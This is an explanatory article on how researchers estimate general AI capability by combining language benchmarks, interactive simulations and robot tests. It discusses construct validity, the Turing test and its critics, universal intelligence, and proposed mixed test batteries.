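# Testing general AI capability with language benchmarks, interactive simulations and robots together

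## What do language, simulation and robot tests each measure?

General AI capability is the range of tasks that one AI system can carry out, rather than its skill at a single task such as translation or chess. Nobody can observe that range directly, so researchers estimate it with three main kinds of test. In a language benchmark, a system answers a fixed set of written questions. In an interactive simulation, it acts inside a game or a simulated world. In a robot test, it controls a physical machine. A test battery is a set of different tests that researchers give to the same system, interpreting the scores together.

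An *evaluation modality* is the kind of situation in which a system takes a test. Elsewhere in AI research, "modality" usually means a kind of input, such as text, images or sound. The kind of test and the kind of input vary separately. A quiz about photographs is still a quiz, because the model receives a picture, gives an answer and moves on to the next item. A game likewise stays a game when pictures replace some of the text. *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues, 2025) describes clembench, a collection of dialogue games for language models. Some of its games have both a text-only version and a version with text and images.

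### Written tests

GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, is a simple language benchmark. The model receives the text of one problem and writes a short answer. A program awards a point if the answer matches a stored one. The model's answer does not affect which problem comes next. The score is accuracy, the share of problems answered correctly.

Other written tests differ in answer format and scoring. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Multiple-choice questions appeared in 40.0% of them. The most common scoring method was exact matching, which GSM8K also uses, and 81.3% of the benchmarks used it for at least part of the test. About a fifth allowed partial credit, 17.1% had a language model judge the answers, and 13.0% used human raters.

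A test's *construct* is the ability its designers want to measure, as distinct from the score. For GSM8K, Bean and colleagues give the construct (which they call the phenomenon) as multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to solve word problems, and the metric is exact matching. Construct validity is the degree to which the score supports claims about the ability, and ordinary features of a test can weaken it. Exams that forbid calculators use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them is weak evidence of how it handles large numbers. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the review require answers in a structured, machine-readable format such as JSON, so a model that reasons correctly but gets the format wrong may lose the mark.

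### Interactive simulations

In an interactive simulation, the system's output changes what it receives next. In clembench's version of the word game Taboo, for example, one copy of a language model has to describe a word without using it or several related words, and another copy has to guess it. In a game that Schlangen and colleagues reproduce, the word was "ugly", and the describer offered a clue about something unpleasant to look at. The guesser answered "eyesore", so the describer had to find a new clue that took the wrong guess into account.

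This cycle is the *observation-action loop*. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, write the choice of an action as

$a_k \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, h_k, m_k)$

At step $k$ the system chooses an action $a_k$ based on the goal $g$, the interaction history $h_k$ and the contents of its memory $m_k$. Its way of choosing is called its policy, $\pi$. The action changes or queries the environment, which returns a new observation $o_{k+1}$. That observation joins the history or the memory before the next choice. On a written test, $o_{k+1}$ is the next question, and nothing the system did affects it.

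Some tests look like one kind but work like another. Bean and colleagues include a mock shopping website, where a model makes purchases, among their language benchmarks. Each click can bring up a different page, so the test is an interactive simulation even though most of its content is text. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave language models control of several robot bodies, most of them simulated. One task, oneshot_course, is close to a written question, although the answer drives a robot. The model gets a map of an L-shaped hallway and must write the whole sequence of commands before the robot moves, with no camera images along the way.

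The *harness* is the software between the model and the environment. It controls what the model receives, which actions it can take and what feedback comes back. In Taboo, the harness is called the Game Master. It sends each player the rules, requires clues to begin with "CLUE:", and passes every clue and guess to the other player. Robot harnesses do the same with camera images and movement commands, and their design can change scores considerably.

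Scoring is easy to automate in a simulation because a program can read the full state of the simulated world. The score may be points in a game, the share of attempts that succeed, or credit for partial progress. *BiDex-100* (2026), a benchmark for simulated two-handed manipulation, has a task in which the robot loads three cans onto a dish rack. Picking up a can earns 10 points and setting it in place earns 20 or 25, for a total of 100. A system that places one can and drops the next on the way to the rack gets 40 points, but the attempt would count as a failure under a plain success rate.

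Researchers call a test *embodied* when the system perceives and acts through a body, whether simulated or physical. A test that uses a simulated humanoid in a kitchen is therefore both an interactive simulation and an embodied test, while the word game Taboo is interactive but not embodied.

### Physical robots

A physical robot goes through the same loop. Its observations are camera images, joint positions and sometimes force or touch readings, and its actions become motor movements. Chen and colleagues list five things that change once actions have physical effects. The robot's sensors cover only part of the scene. No simulation fully predicts the effect of a move. Some mistakes are permanent, such as breaking a glass. The world keeps moving while the system computes its next action. Success can be hard to confirm because no software has a complete record of where everything is.

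Berman and colleagues paused their simulator while a language model worked out its next command. A walking robot can't be paused this way, because it has to keep its balance. The delay matters less for a fixed arm, which can hold still between commands.

Simulation and robot tests can use the same measures. *Towards Open-World Mobile Manipulation in Homes* (2024) describes a competition in which robots had to find an object and carry it to a certain type of surface. All entries ran in simulation, and the best three also ran on a physical robot. An attempt counted as an overall success if the object ended up on the right type of surface. Partial success was measured separately for four stages: finding the object, grasping it, finding the destination, and placing the object there. The organisers also counted the actions in each attempt as a proxy for efficiency. On the physical robot, any collision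 with the surroundings ended the attempt as a failure.

### Loading a dishwasher three ways

Researchers sometimes test a model on the same situation in more than one way. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) presented six everyday scenarios to Claude, Anthropic's family of general-purpose models, both as written hypotheticals and with the model controlling a simulated robot. Loading a dishwasher can serve as a similar example, with a test on a physical robot arm added.

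A written test question might be how to load plates, cups and cutlery into a dishwasher, perhaps with a photograph of the open machine. A grader compares the answer with a list of points, such as plates upright in the lower rack and cutlery in the basket. A good answer requires language comprehension, knowledge of how dishwashers work and a sensible order of steps, as well as image interpretation if there is a photograph. The model does not have to locate a plate in three dimensions, grip it or detect that it has slipped. Physical Intelligence, a company that builds models for robots, compares explaining a physical task to giving someone instructions for playing the violin. Even an expert's instructions are little more than a starting point, and the student still has to practise.

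Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a ready-made simulated test. A language model controls a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head, and must move a dish from a table into a dishwasher rack. The model first gets five practice attempts, each in a new scene, and carries forward only the files it wrote during them, such as notes and code. It then makes ten scored attempts in scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. An attempt earns the full 100 points if the dish rests in the rack and the robot's hands are away from it, or partial credit for partial progress.

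*BiGym 2.0* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same humanoid, with simpler grippers, for more complete jobs, such as loading plates at the bottom of the dishwasher, cups at the top and cutlery into its own basket. The system or its program receives three camera images of only 84 by 84 pixels and readings of the robot's own joints. It sends back 20 or 21 numbers at each step, with 50 steps per simulated second. Fourteen of the numbers are targets for the arm joints and two work the grippers. The rest set walking speed, turning and body height, and in some tasks the forward lean of the torso. The inputs don't include the plates' coordinates, so the system has to work them out from the images.

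"Loaded" also needs an exact definition. The original *BiGym* (2024) counts the plates as loaded once they all touch the bottom tray and the grippers have let go, however the plates stand. The newer benchmark by Zhang and colleagues also requires a placed plate to be within a tolerance of the right position and orientation, and everything must stay in place for one second.

To load the simulated dishwasher, a system needs to know roughly where dishes go, judge depth and position, coordinate its movements and recover when a grasp fails. It does not need to explain anything in words. In BiGym 2.0, a separate controller works the legs, so the system does not need to keep the robot upright either. Friction, wet glass and faulty sensors affect the test only to the extent that the simulator includes them.

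*The First WARA Robotics Mobile Manipulation Challenge* (2025) describes a comparable test with physical robots, based on laboratory work. Robots had to pick randomly positioned plastic bottles and beakers out of a bin and insert them onto the pins of a dishwasher tray. The organisers planned for a range of difficulty. In the easiest version, an arm on a fixed base handles identical opaque items with QR codes for the camera to read. In the hardest, the robot moves around a large workspace and handles a mixture of transparent objects, whose edges and surfaces are hard to see in a camera image.

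In this version, the robot has to cope with real sensor noise and real contact as well as the difficulties in the simulation, and no two grasps are exactly alike. The test is still limited, because people unloaded the tray by hand and the teams practised with only two types of container. Loading every beaker also wouldn't show that a robot could answer questions about them.

### Which systems can take all three

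A *robot policy* is the program or model that turns a robot's observations into actions. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that conventional policies learn from demonstrations or rewards. A policy that learned to grasp objects in this way produces motor commands and no text, so it cannot answer a written question.

A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, is a model that already handles text and images and that developers then train on robot data to produce movements directly. The newsletter Understanding AI uses RT-2 as an example, the 2023 Google model for which the company coined the term. RT-2 received an image from the robot's camera and an instruction, such as moving a drink can to a photograph of a certain singer. It returned a string of numbers for the position, angle and opening of the gripper. The arm moved a few inches, the model received a new image,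 and the cycle repeated, perhaps dozens of times for one task. To collect the training data, Google had people remotely operate 13 robots over 17 months, for more than 130,000 task demonstrations.

Developers build and test VLAs as controllers and do not give them written tests, even though VLAs inherit a good deal from language models. Some VLAs do generate text, such as a description of the next sub-task, but they use it to guide their own movements. *World Action Agent* (2026) also cites earlier work suggesting that training a model to predict actions can weaken its general reasoning.

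A *language-model agent* is a general-purpose language model that acts through tools or code. The essay *Robot-Use Agents* treats the robot as one more such tool. It argues that people can already connect these agents to any digital tool and may soon be able to connect them to any physical robot. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) studies agents that handle objects using only their existing reasoning and tool use, without demonstrations or robot training.

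In the tests by Berman and colleagues, a language model could control a robot by setting motor forces step by step, writing a control program, training a new policy, or giving high-level orders to an existing policy. A vision-language-action model (VLA) can therefore be one of the agent's tools. In BiGym 2.0, the agent writes its program during a practice phase, and the program then runs the scored attempts without further calls to the language model.

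With these connections, the same model can solve GSM8K problems as text, play Taboo through a Game Master and move an arm through a control program. Conventional policies and VLAs can't do all three, so comparing one system across all three kinds of test requires a language-model agent. How well such agents control robots has to be measured separately.

### Human baselines and saturation

A score is easier to interpret next to a *human baseline*, the measured performance of people on the same test. Schlangen and colleagues report human baselines for four of their games, from participants who played 10 to 15 rounds of each. People averaged 80.5 out of 100 at Taboo and 72 at the word puzzle Wordle. A score of 80 at Taboo is therefore about average for people, though it might look mediocre without the baseline. Many tests lack one. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 32.4% of benchmark papers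 included a comparison with humans.

A test is *saturated* when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. If two models answer 99 and 100 out of 100 questions correctly, the difference may come down to one badly worded question. For robot tasks, Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) uses a working threshold of at least 80% success by the best policy, so even that policy may fail a saturated task up to one time in five.

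## Why might one kind of test not be enough?

A language-model agent can take written, simulated and robot tests, but running all three takes more time and money than running just one. The extra work is worthwhile only if each kind of test gives information that the others don't. Some philosophers and computer scientists have argued that a single well-chosen test would be enough, and the best-known candidate is a conversation.

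### Conversation as a test of everything

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the usual modern version, the Turing test, the interrogator questions a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the interrogator can't reliably tell them apart.

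Turing chose questions and answers because they suit almost any field of human activity. In his sample dialogue, the interrogator asks for a sonnet, an addition and a chess move. The player declines the sonnet, takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764, and finds a checkmate. The player gives the sum as 105,621 instead of 105,721, an error that a person might easily make.

Turing also wanted to test intellectual abilities separately from physical ones. Typed messages hide the players' bodies and voices, and the interrogator can't ask for a practical demonstration. He thought it unfair to mark a machine down for doing badly in a beauty contest, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. A machine could therefore pass by talking sensibly about physical tasks, such as loading a dishwasher, without ever having to do them.

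Turing conceded that a machine might fail the imitation game because it thinks very differently from a person. He called this a strong objection, but saw no need to worry about it if a machine could play the game well. Failing the game would therefore not show whether a machine can think, although passing would count in its favour.

In *Can Machines Think?*, an essay first published in 1985, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2004) argued that people badly underestimate how demanding the Turing test is. He claimed that nothing could pass it without being able to do indefinitely many other intelligent things. A reader's review of his collected essays, *Daniel Dennett, Brainchildren* (2010), lists experience of living in the world, humour and a grasp of the context behind a question among the things a conversation draws on. Explaining why a joke about a wet dog in a lift is funny, for instance,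 requires knowing what wet dogs do, how small a lift is and how strangers behave in one.

Dennett compared the Turing test to a quick check of whether a city is great: can a visitor hear a symphony orchestra and see a Rembrandt there on a random day? Few cities have both without having much else to offer. But the check fails if a city hires an orchestra and borrows a painting just to pass it.

Dennett's defence applies only to the full test. Firschein's mailing-list summary of the essay, *Turing Tests* (1986), reports his conclusion that the unrestricted version is "plenty strong if well used", and his complaint that weakened versions were everywhere. The Loebner Prize, a yearly contest for conversational programs that began in 1991, is a later example. Dennett chaired its committee for three years, and his foreword to *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, Roberts and Beber, 2008) calls the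 contest a truncated and dumbed-down version of the test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, fairly unsubtle questions were enough to expose all the programs that entered in the 1990s.

In the test that Dennett defended, the interrogator can change the subject, follow up a suspicious answer and invent a question that nobody has asked before. A language benchmark with a fixed set of written questions allows none of this, so his argument does not apply to a high score on one.

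The length of the conversation also matters. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. The blog post *Why I still think Turing's insight matters* (2025) treats that level as already reached, but points out that Turing offered it as a forecast, not a pass mark. Its author doubts that even the best chatbots could keep most people convinced for hours, let alone a month. The post gives no experiment to support this doubt, though it is easy to test.

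The philosopher Ned Block objected that a machine could pass the full test without being intelligent. In his example, a program stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of up to an hour and passes by looking up each answer. Nobody could build such a table, because it would need far more entries than any physical store could hold. The example therefore does not refute Dennett's claim about machines that can be built.

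Block also argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that defining intelligence as passing the Turing test treats a measuring instrument as infallible. Under that definition, nobody could ask whether an intelligent machine had failed for an irrelevant reason. Equating general capability with a benchmark score causes the same problem, since a model can lose marks simply for writing its answer in the wrong format.

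### What one score predicts about a person

People who score above average on one mental test usually score above average on others, which is one reason to trust a single test. In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. Later researchers found the same pattern across many mental tests, including vocabulary, memory and abstract puzzles.

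A simple model of this pattern gives each person one general factor, which psychologists call $g$:

$x_{ij} = \lambda_j g_i + e_{ij}$

Here $x_{ij}$ is person $i$'s score on test $j$, and $g_i$ is that person's level on the general factor, with both on a standard scale. The loading $\lambda_j$ is how strongly test $j$ is linked to the factor. The remainder, $e_{ij}$, covers skills specific to the test, as well as luck. If the remainders are unrelated to one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings.

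Even among humans, one good test only partly predicts the others. If a reasoning test has a loading of 0.8 and a memory test has a loading of 0.7, their correlation is 0.56. Squaring that gives 0.31, so the reasoning score accounts for about 31% of the variation in memory scores. This makes it a useful predictor for a large group of people but a rough one for any individual.

### A formula for universal intelligence

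Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure in 2007 that does not rely on human scores at all. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and gave the definition a mathematical form. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, present it as

$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu(\pi)$

Here $\pi$ is again the agent's policy. Each $\mu$ is an environment, including how it responds to actions and assigns rewards. $E$ is the set of all computable environments, those that a computer program can fully describe. $V_\mu(\pi)$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The result, $\Upsilon(\pi)$, is the agent's universal intelligence.

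The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simple environments more weight, and each extra bit of description halves the weight. The weights have to be unequal because a fixed total can't be divided evenly among infinitely many environments.

To see how the sum works, suppose there are only two environments, a maze whose shortest program is 2 bits long and a card game whose shortest program is 4 bits long. (Real programs are much longer.) The maze then has a weight of 1/4 and the card game a weight of 1/16. Agent P scores 0.8 in the maze and 0.4 in the card game, for a total of 0.2 + 0.025 = 0.225. Agent Q scores 0.4 in the maze and 0.8 in the card game, for a total of 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15, so P is rated more intelligent.

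The length of a program depends on the computer or programming language that runs it, which theorists call the reference machine. On a different machine, the card game might take 2 bits and the maze 4. The weights would then swap, so Q would score 0.225 and P would score 0.15, even though neither agent has changed. Description lengths on any two general-purpose machines can differ only by a limited amount, because a fixed-length translator program can convert one machine's programs for the other. That limit can still be large. A difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million, and the formula doesn't specify which machine is the right one.

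Nobody can calculate the score exactly either. To be sure of $K(\mu)$, a researcher would have to rule out every shorter program that might describe the same environment. Some of those programs run for a very long time and others never stop, and no general method can tell which are which (the halting problem). Schaul and colleagues add that the formula ignores computing time, so two agents that choose the same actions get the same score even if one would need unlimited time to choose.

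Schaul and colleagues' practical version replaces $K(\mu)$ with the length of a given description plus the logarithm of the environment's running time. It also gives the agent a time budget and averages its rewards over a sample of environments. To keep the job manageable, they sample only from games, and they accept that this introduces a bias. The agent first practises without being scored, decides when to stop, and then makes scored attempts. Artificial Analysis' dishwasher test also separates practice from scored attempts, but its testers fix the number of each.

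Universal intelligence is a single number, but it only weakly supports using a single kind of test, because it adds up performance across every environment in $E$. Written questions alone would cover only a small part of $E$. A simulated kitchen belongs to $E$ because it is a program. Physical robots fit less easily, because a real kitchen belongs to $E$ only if some program could describe it completely.

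### Harnad's robot and French's questions

The idea of testing both words and actions is older than computers. In 1637 René Descartes argued that no machine could arrange words to answer whatever people said to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that he also thought no machine could have enough different organs to act in every situation in life as reason lets people act. Turing's game tests only the first of these abilities, the use of words.

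The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued that a test of whether a machine can match people should include physical actions, because people can do much more than exchange messages. He also held that the symbols in a text-only machine are ungrounded, meaning that the machine has had no contact with the things its words refer to. For example, it may use the word "plate" correctly without ever having seen or touched one.

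Harnad's Total Turing Test therefore removes the screen between the interrogator and the players. The machine has to see, hear, move and handle objects as a person does, in addition to holding a conversation. French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, describes where this test falls on Harnad's scale of five levels:

| Level | What the machine has to match |
|---|---|
| t1 | Human performance on a restricted or "toy" task |
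| T2 | Human conversation in writing, as in Turing's test |
| T3 | Conversation together with sensing and acting, as in the Total Turing Test |
| T4 | The human body's internal structure as well, including its neural wiring |
| T5 | The human body in every physical detail |

Harnad considered the right level to be T3, which combines a language test with a physical robot test. His view is in effect an argument for using at least two modalities.

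Robert French, a cognitive scientist, thought the extra level was unnecessary because typed questions can already reveal that a machine has no body. He proposed "subcognitive" questions, which draw on associations people build up over a lifetime without noticing. For example, a tester could ask how good the name "Flugly" would be for a glamorous film star and for a child's teddy bear. The tester could also ask for a rating of dry leaves as hiding places, or of the smell of a hospital corridor.

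The interrogator first asks a large sample of people a long list of such questions and records how their answers vary. During the test, both players answer the same questions, and the interrogator judges the one whose answers are statistically closer to the sample's to be the human. French thought that with enough questions this method would always identify a machine that had not lived a human life.

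Some of French's questions are directly about the body. In one, the players press their palms together, fold down both middle fingers until the knuckles touch, and then try to separate the other pairs of fingers one at a time. The ring fingers won't separate. A person can find this out by trying it, but a machine without human hands would need a detailed theory of hand muscles. Another question is whether holding cola in the mouth feels more like a slap or a foot waking up after going numb, and everyone he asked chose the foot.

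If French is right, a conversation can reveal facts about the body, and a Total Turing Test would only make a very hard test harder. But a test that every non-human would fail is a poor measure of general intelligence, as French says. A person born with eyes on their knees could fail because they would give unusual answers about long trousers and falling off bicycles. People from other cultures and people with disabilities could fail too. French compares the test to one that certifies people as strong if they can lift a 5,000-pound rock. Anyone who lifted it would presumably be strong, but nobody can lift it, so the test is useless for finding out who is strong.

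Today's language models also cast doubt on French's assumption that a machine would need human experience to give human answers. Written text contains millions of people's reports about smells, names and numb feet, and a model that learns from them might match the human pattern of answers without having a body. The ring-finger trick has been in print since at least 2000, so a model may have learned it from text. Only new questions, on subjects people have rarely written about, could distinguish answers that come from experience from those that come from reading.

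Testers can avoid much of this dispute by not requiring machines to imitate people. In *Is the Turing Test Still Relevant?*, Mueller distinguishes competence, doing a task at least as well as a typical person, from verisimilitude, doing it in a way that nobody could tell apart from human performances. General capability requires only competence, so a machine that adds correctly in a millisecond is capable at arithmetic even though its speed shows that it isn't human.

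By this standard, French's case against adding a robot is much weaker. His questions can reveal that a machine lacks human hands, but not how well it grips a wet plate with the hands it has. Mueller also responds to Harnad's claims that the purely verbal level (T2) can be gamed and that the sensing-and-acting level (T3) is the most useful. He replies that T3 includes everything in T2, so it would be harder to pass and perhaps even less useful. He therefore lowers the target from an able-bodied adult to a two-year-old child and designs a battery of simple tasks for that level.

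### Skill that developers can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet objects to inferring general intelligence from skill at a task, whatever the task. A human chess champion is very probably intelligent. Nobody is born knowing chess, so the champion must have used a general ability to learn it, and could have used the same ability to learn many other things. A chess program may have gained its skill differently. Its developers can produce almost any level of skill by supplying enough training data or by building in knowledge of the task, which Chollet calls priors.

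The history of chess suggests that one kind of test may not be enough. Schaul and colleagues say that researchers once expected progress in chess to produce techniques for real-world problems, but that it did not. Superhuman game-playing programs can also fail when the rules change slightly or an opponent plays in an unusual way.

Chollet proposes to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account its priors, its experience and the difficulty of the new tasks. Suppose two systems with the same starting knowledge learn to load a dishwasher equally well. If one needed five practice attempts and the other 100,000 demonstrations, the first learned more efficiently. The comparison is harder for a language-model agent, because its experience also includes the enormous amount of text it had already trained on.

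This argument supports adding other kinds of test only indirectly. Developers can train systems to do well at a game or with a robot arm, just as they can for a written exam, so a battery of three familiar tests might measure only three separately trained skills. Using several modalities makes such training harder, since data for one kind of test may be of little use for another, but it matters more that the tasks are new to the system than that they are varied. Chollet's own proposal, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), is a single benchmark designed to rely only on priors close to those that people are born with.

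He also grants that a skill score is adequate when the task itself is the goal. A restaurant owner who wants clean plates may not care how the robot learned to load them. How a system learned matters when someone uses its score to predict performance on a task it has never attempted.

### Whether a demonstration has to be physical

Dennett and Turing trusted an open conversation to reveal general ability. In *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, Tan and Jaiswal (2023) argue that most careful researchers would not be fully convinced that an AI system was an artificial general intelligence (AGI) until it had controlled a robot successfully in live, uncontrolled conditions for an extended period. They define AGI as an autonomous machine that matches or surpasses people at learning and reasoning across diverse tasks and a broad range of environments. Because no accepted test for AGI exists,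 they expect its recognition to depend on a consensus among leading researchers.

Part of their argument is that a sentence gives one interpretation of a situation and leaves out most of the details. They give the example of someone asking, "Can I eat this banana, and why?" The answer may depend on whose banana it is, whether the person has an allergy, whether the meal has started and whether the banana is made of wax. Someone writing a test question has to specify most of these details in advance or omit them, while a robot in a kitchen has to discover them.

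Tan and Jaiswal also point out that the real world is unpredictable and never repeats itself exactly. Billions of people get food and find their way around every day, but only some could pass the American bar exam, as GPT-4 did. Ordinary life can require the whole range of human abilities at short notice, and they think a long stretch of it would show whether those abilities work together.

Their conclusion is about what would persuade people, but they offer no survey of researchers to support it. They also argue partly by elimination. Superhuman chess did not persuade people that AGI had arrived, nor did broad factual knowledge, and they doubt that written tests of common sense would, so they conclude that real-world performance must be the better sign. But even if the other three fall short, that does not show that real-world performance would persuade people. Some of their evidence comes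 from the language models of 2023, which did badly on common-sense questions, and it can't be applied to current models without new tests.

A person with severe paralysis may be unable to load a dishwasher and still be a brilliant mathematician, so physical skill can't be a requirement for general intelligence. Tan and Jaiswal consider a related view, that general intelligence might consist of planning and reasoning, while motor control belongs to robotics. They answer that a good plan must account for the body. A system can't choose a route through a building without knowing whether it fits through the doorways. This is a good reason to test planning with a body, but it doesn't show that weak motor control makes the planner less intelligent.

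A robot trial would not be enough alone either. A machine could run a household for a year without showing whether it can prove a theorem. Robot trials are also hard to standardize, since two robots that spend a month in different homes have taken different tests. Müller and Ayesh (2012) note in *Revisiting Turing and His Test* that the more complex and changeable an environment is, the harder it is to build a benchmark from it.

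### From people to machines

Relying on a single test means inferring other abilities from one, and most people trust that inference because of their experience with other people. It works for humans for two separate reasons: scores on different mental tests are correlated, and nearly every adult can recognise a plate, pick it up and put it somewhere else. Mental tests seldom measure the second kind of ability because it is so ordinary. An employer can assume that a good mathematician will be able to load a dishwasher, mainly because almost everyone can, rather than because of mathematics scores.

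Neither reason automatically applies to machines. People share a body plan, a similar brain and a long childhood of handling objects, but a machine may have none of these. A calculator excels at arithmetic but can do nothing else, and a conventional robot policy can grasp a cup but can't answer a question about it. Across a collection of calculators, chess programs and robot policies, scores on different tests might be unrelated or even negatively correlated, because each developer chose one skill and neglected the others.

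General-purpose language models are a more promising case, since one model uses much of the same machinery for different tasks. Their scores might well rise together, and researchers can calculate correlations among models just as they do among people. But the correlations could have a different cause. A company with a larger budget may improve its model's mathematics and its robot control through separate training efforts. The two scores would then be correlated across companies even if neither skill helped the other, and the correlation could stop holding as soon as a company funded only one of them.

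To settle the question, researchers need to test the same systems in all three ways. The systems should come from many developers and include different designs, and the tasks should be new to all of them. The systems should also use comparable harnesses, so that differences in camera images or available commands aren't mistaken for differences in ability. Tests on which every system fails or scores near the maximum don't help, because a correlation can't be measured unless scores vary.

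A correlation between two kinds of test is hard to estimate from a few systems. If 10 systems show a correlation of 0.6 between a written test and a robot test, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.89, so the true relationship could be very strong or absent. With 50 systems, the interval narrows to about 0.39 to 0.75. Both intervals assume that the systems are independent, but models that share training data or a common ancestor are not.

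Robot scores also need to be based on enough attempts. A system that succeeds half the time in the long run will often score anywhere from 34% to 66% over ten attempts by chance. Noise of that size makes a correlation look weaker than it is, so a low correlation from a short trial would be poor evidence that the two abilities are separate.

A stricter check is to fit the relationship between written and robot scores on one group of models, then use it to predict the robot scores of models from other developers or a later generation. Researchers should compare these predictions with a forecast based only on release date and training cost. If adding the written score doesn't improve that forecast, the score may only reflect the general progress of the field.

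Experiments on a single model could help identify the cause. Developers could give one copy of a model extra training in written reasoning, leave another copy alone, then test both on a robot. They could also train a copy on robot movements and retest its reasoning. *World Action Agent* cites work suggesting that this second kind of training weakens reasoning. If both skills relied on a shared general ability, the training would be expected to improve reasoning instead.

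If written scores predicted new systems' robot scores about as accurately as repeating the robot test does, there would be little reason to keep paying for robot trials. If the predictions held only for models of one design, a written test could replace the other two for those models, but models of a new design would still need all three.

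## What mixed batteries have been proposed, and do they count physical ability?

Researchers have designed mixed test batteries for general AI since at least 2008. Most of the early designs gave the machine a body, usually a simulated one. The best-known recent designs focus on mental abilities, and critics object that this leaves out much of what people can do.

### A decathlon for an artificial toddler

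Mueller built the Cognitive Decathlon, a test battery, around the abilities of a two-year-old. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, paid for the design as part of a programme on AI systems modelled on the brain. Despite its name, the battery has about 20 tasks, which cover vision, search and navigation, manual skills, memory, language, and basic control of the eyes and hands.

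Many of the tasks build on one another. In one manual task, the agent presses buttons to operate an unfamiliar machine, such as a remote-controlled vehicle, until it has learned what each button does. An instructor then drives the vehicle to a goal while the agent watches, and the agent can copy the button presses. In the next task, the agent sees the vehicle move but can't see which buttons the instructor presses, so it has to infer the goal and work out how to reach it.

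Mueller planned to score the tasks for competence at first, for example by checking that the agent visited every target light in a room. Later the agent would also have to show patterns that psychologists find in people. When people plan a route through many points, their routes are only about 5% longer than the shortest possible one, and the time they need grows in proportion to the number of points. For hand movements the pattern is Fitts's law, usually written as

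$T = a + b \log_2\left(\frac{2D}{W}\right)$

Here $T$ is the time a person takes to reach a target, $D$ is the distance to it, $W$ is its width, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that researchers fit to the data. Reaching twice as far for a target twice as wide takes the same time, because $D/W$ stays the same. A robot that reached every target equally fast would lose marks for not following the law, although it would not be less capable for it. The rule made sense only because the programme aimed to build brain-like systems.

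The agent needed a body with grippers, a way to move around and roughly 20 to 40 degrees of freedom (separate directions in which its parts can move). The body could be a physical robot or a figure in a realistic virtual world. DARPA did not fund the later phases of the programme, and the decathlon remained a design.

### Coffee and a bag of parts

In 2012, a group of researchers led by IBM engineer Sam Adams published a roadmap towards human-level AI. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) discuss it in *Unsocial Intelligence*, a critical study of how people define AGI. Adams's group thought human intelligence was too varied for any comprehensive, fine-grained measuring system, and aimed instead for a common framework in which researchers could compare results.

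The roadmap's milestones ranged from learning unfamiliar video games to the coffee test, an idea of the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. In this test, a machine has to go into an average American home and make coffee. It must find the coffee, the water and a cup in a kitchen it has never seen, then operate whatever coffee maker is there. The roadmap included both simulated and physical tasks, but its authors offered it as a starting point for discussion and did not turn it into a battery with a fixed score.

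A workshop in Austin, Texas, in January 2015 aimed to replace the Turing test with several events called the Turing Championships. Marcus, Rossi and Veloso (2016) make the case for this in their editorial *Beyond the Turing Test*. They argue that intelligence has many dimensions, so no single test could measure it definitively. They also consider the Turing test too easy to game, and give the example of Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old foreigner, dodged questions and replied with prepared one-liners.

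Most of the workshop's proposals used text, pictures or sound. They included school science exams, questions about films and podcasts, and the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests common sense through short language problems. The main exception was Charles Ortiz's construction challenge, in which a machine has to build something from a bag of parts. Ortiz wanted to test language, perception, reasoning and action together.

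The organisers designed each event to push research into new territory, not to measure one system's range. If one program wins the science exam and another wins the construction challenge, the results don't show whether either program is general. Researchers held a Winograd competition in 2016, but the championships as a whole never became a regular event.

### Narrow programs behind a switch

A team could get around even a rule that the same system must enter every event. It could write 20 separate programs, one for each event, and a small program that recognises the event and starts the right one. The combination might win every event although no part of it is general. Adams, Banavar and Campbell (2016) call this a switch system in *I-athlon*, and they designed their battery partly to defeat it.

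The I-athlon is named after the Olympic decathlon, whose winner may not come first in any single event. The proposal lists 21 candidate events, including planning, translation, video understanding and creativity. Each event should test a few abilities together. For example, in the language understanding event, the system picks the image that matches a verbal description, so it needs vision as well as language.

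This makes a switch harder to build but doesn't rule it out. A team that knows the events in advance can still write a specialist for each one, such as a program that only matches descriptions to images. Unpredictable combinations would be a stronger defence. Testers could form 210 pairs and 1,330 groups of three from 21 abilities, and preparing a specialist for every group would be far more work than preparing 21.

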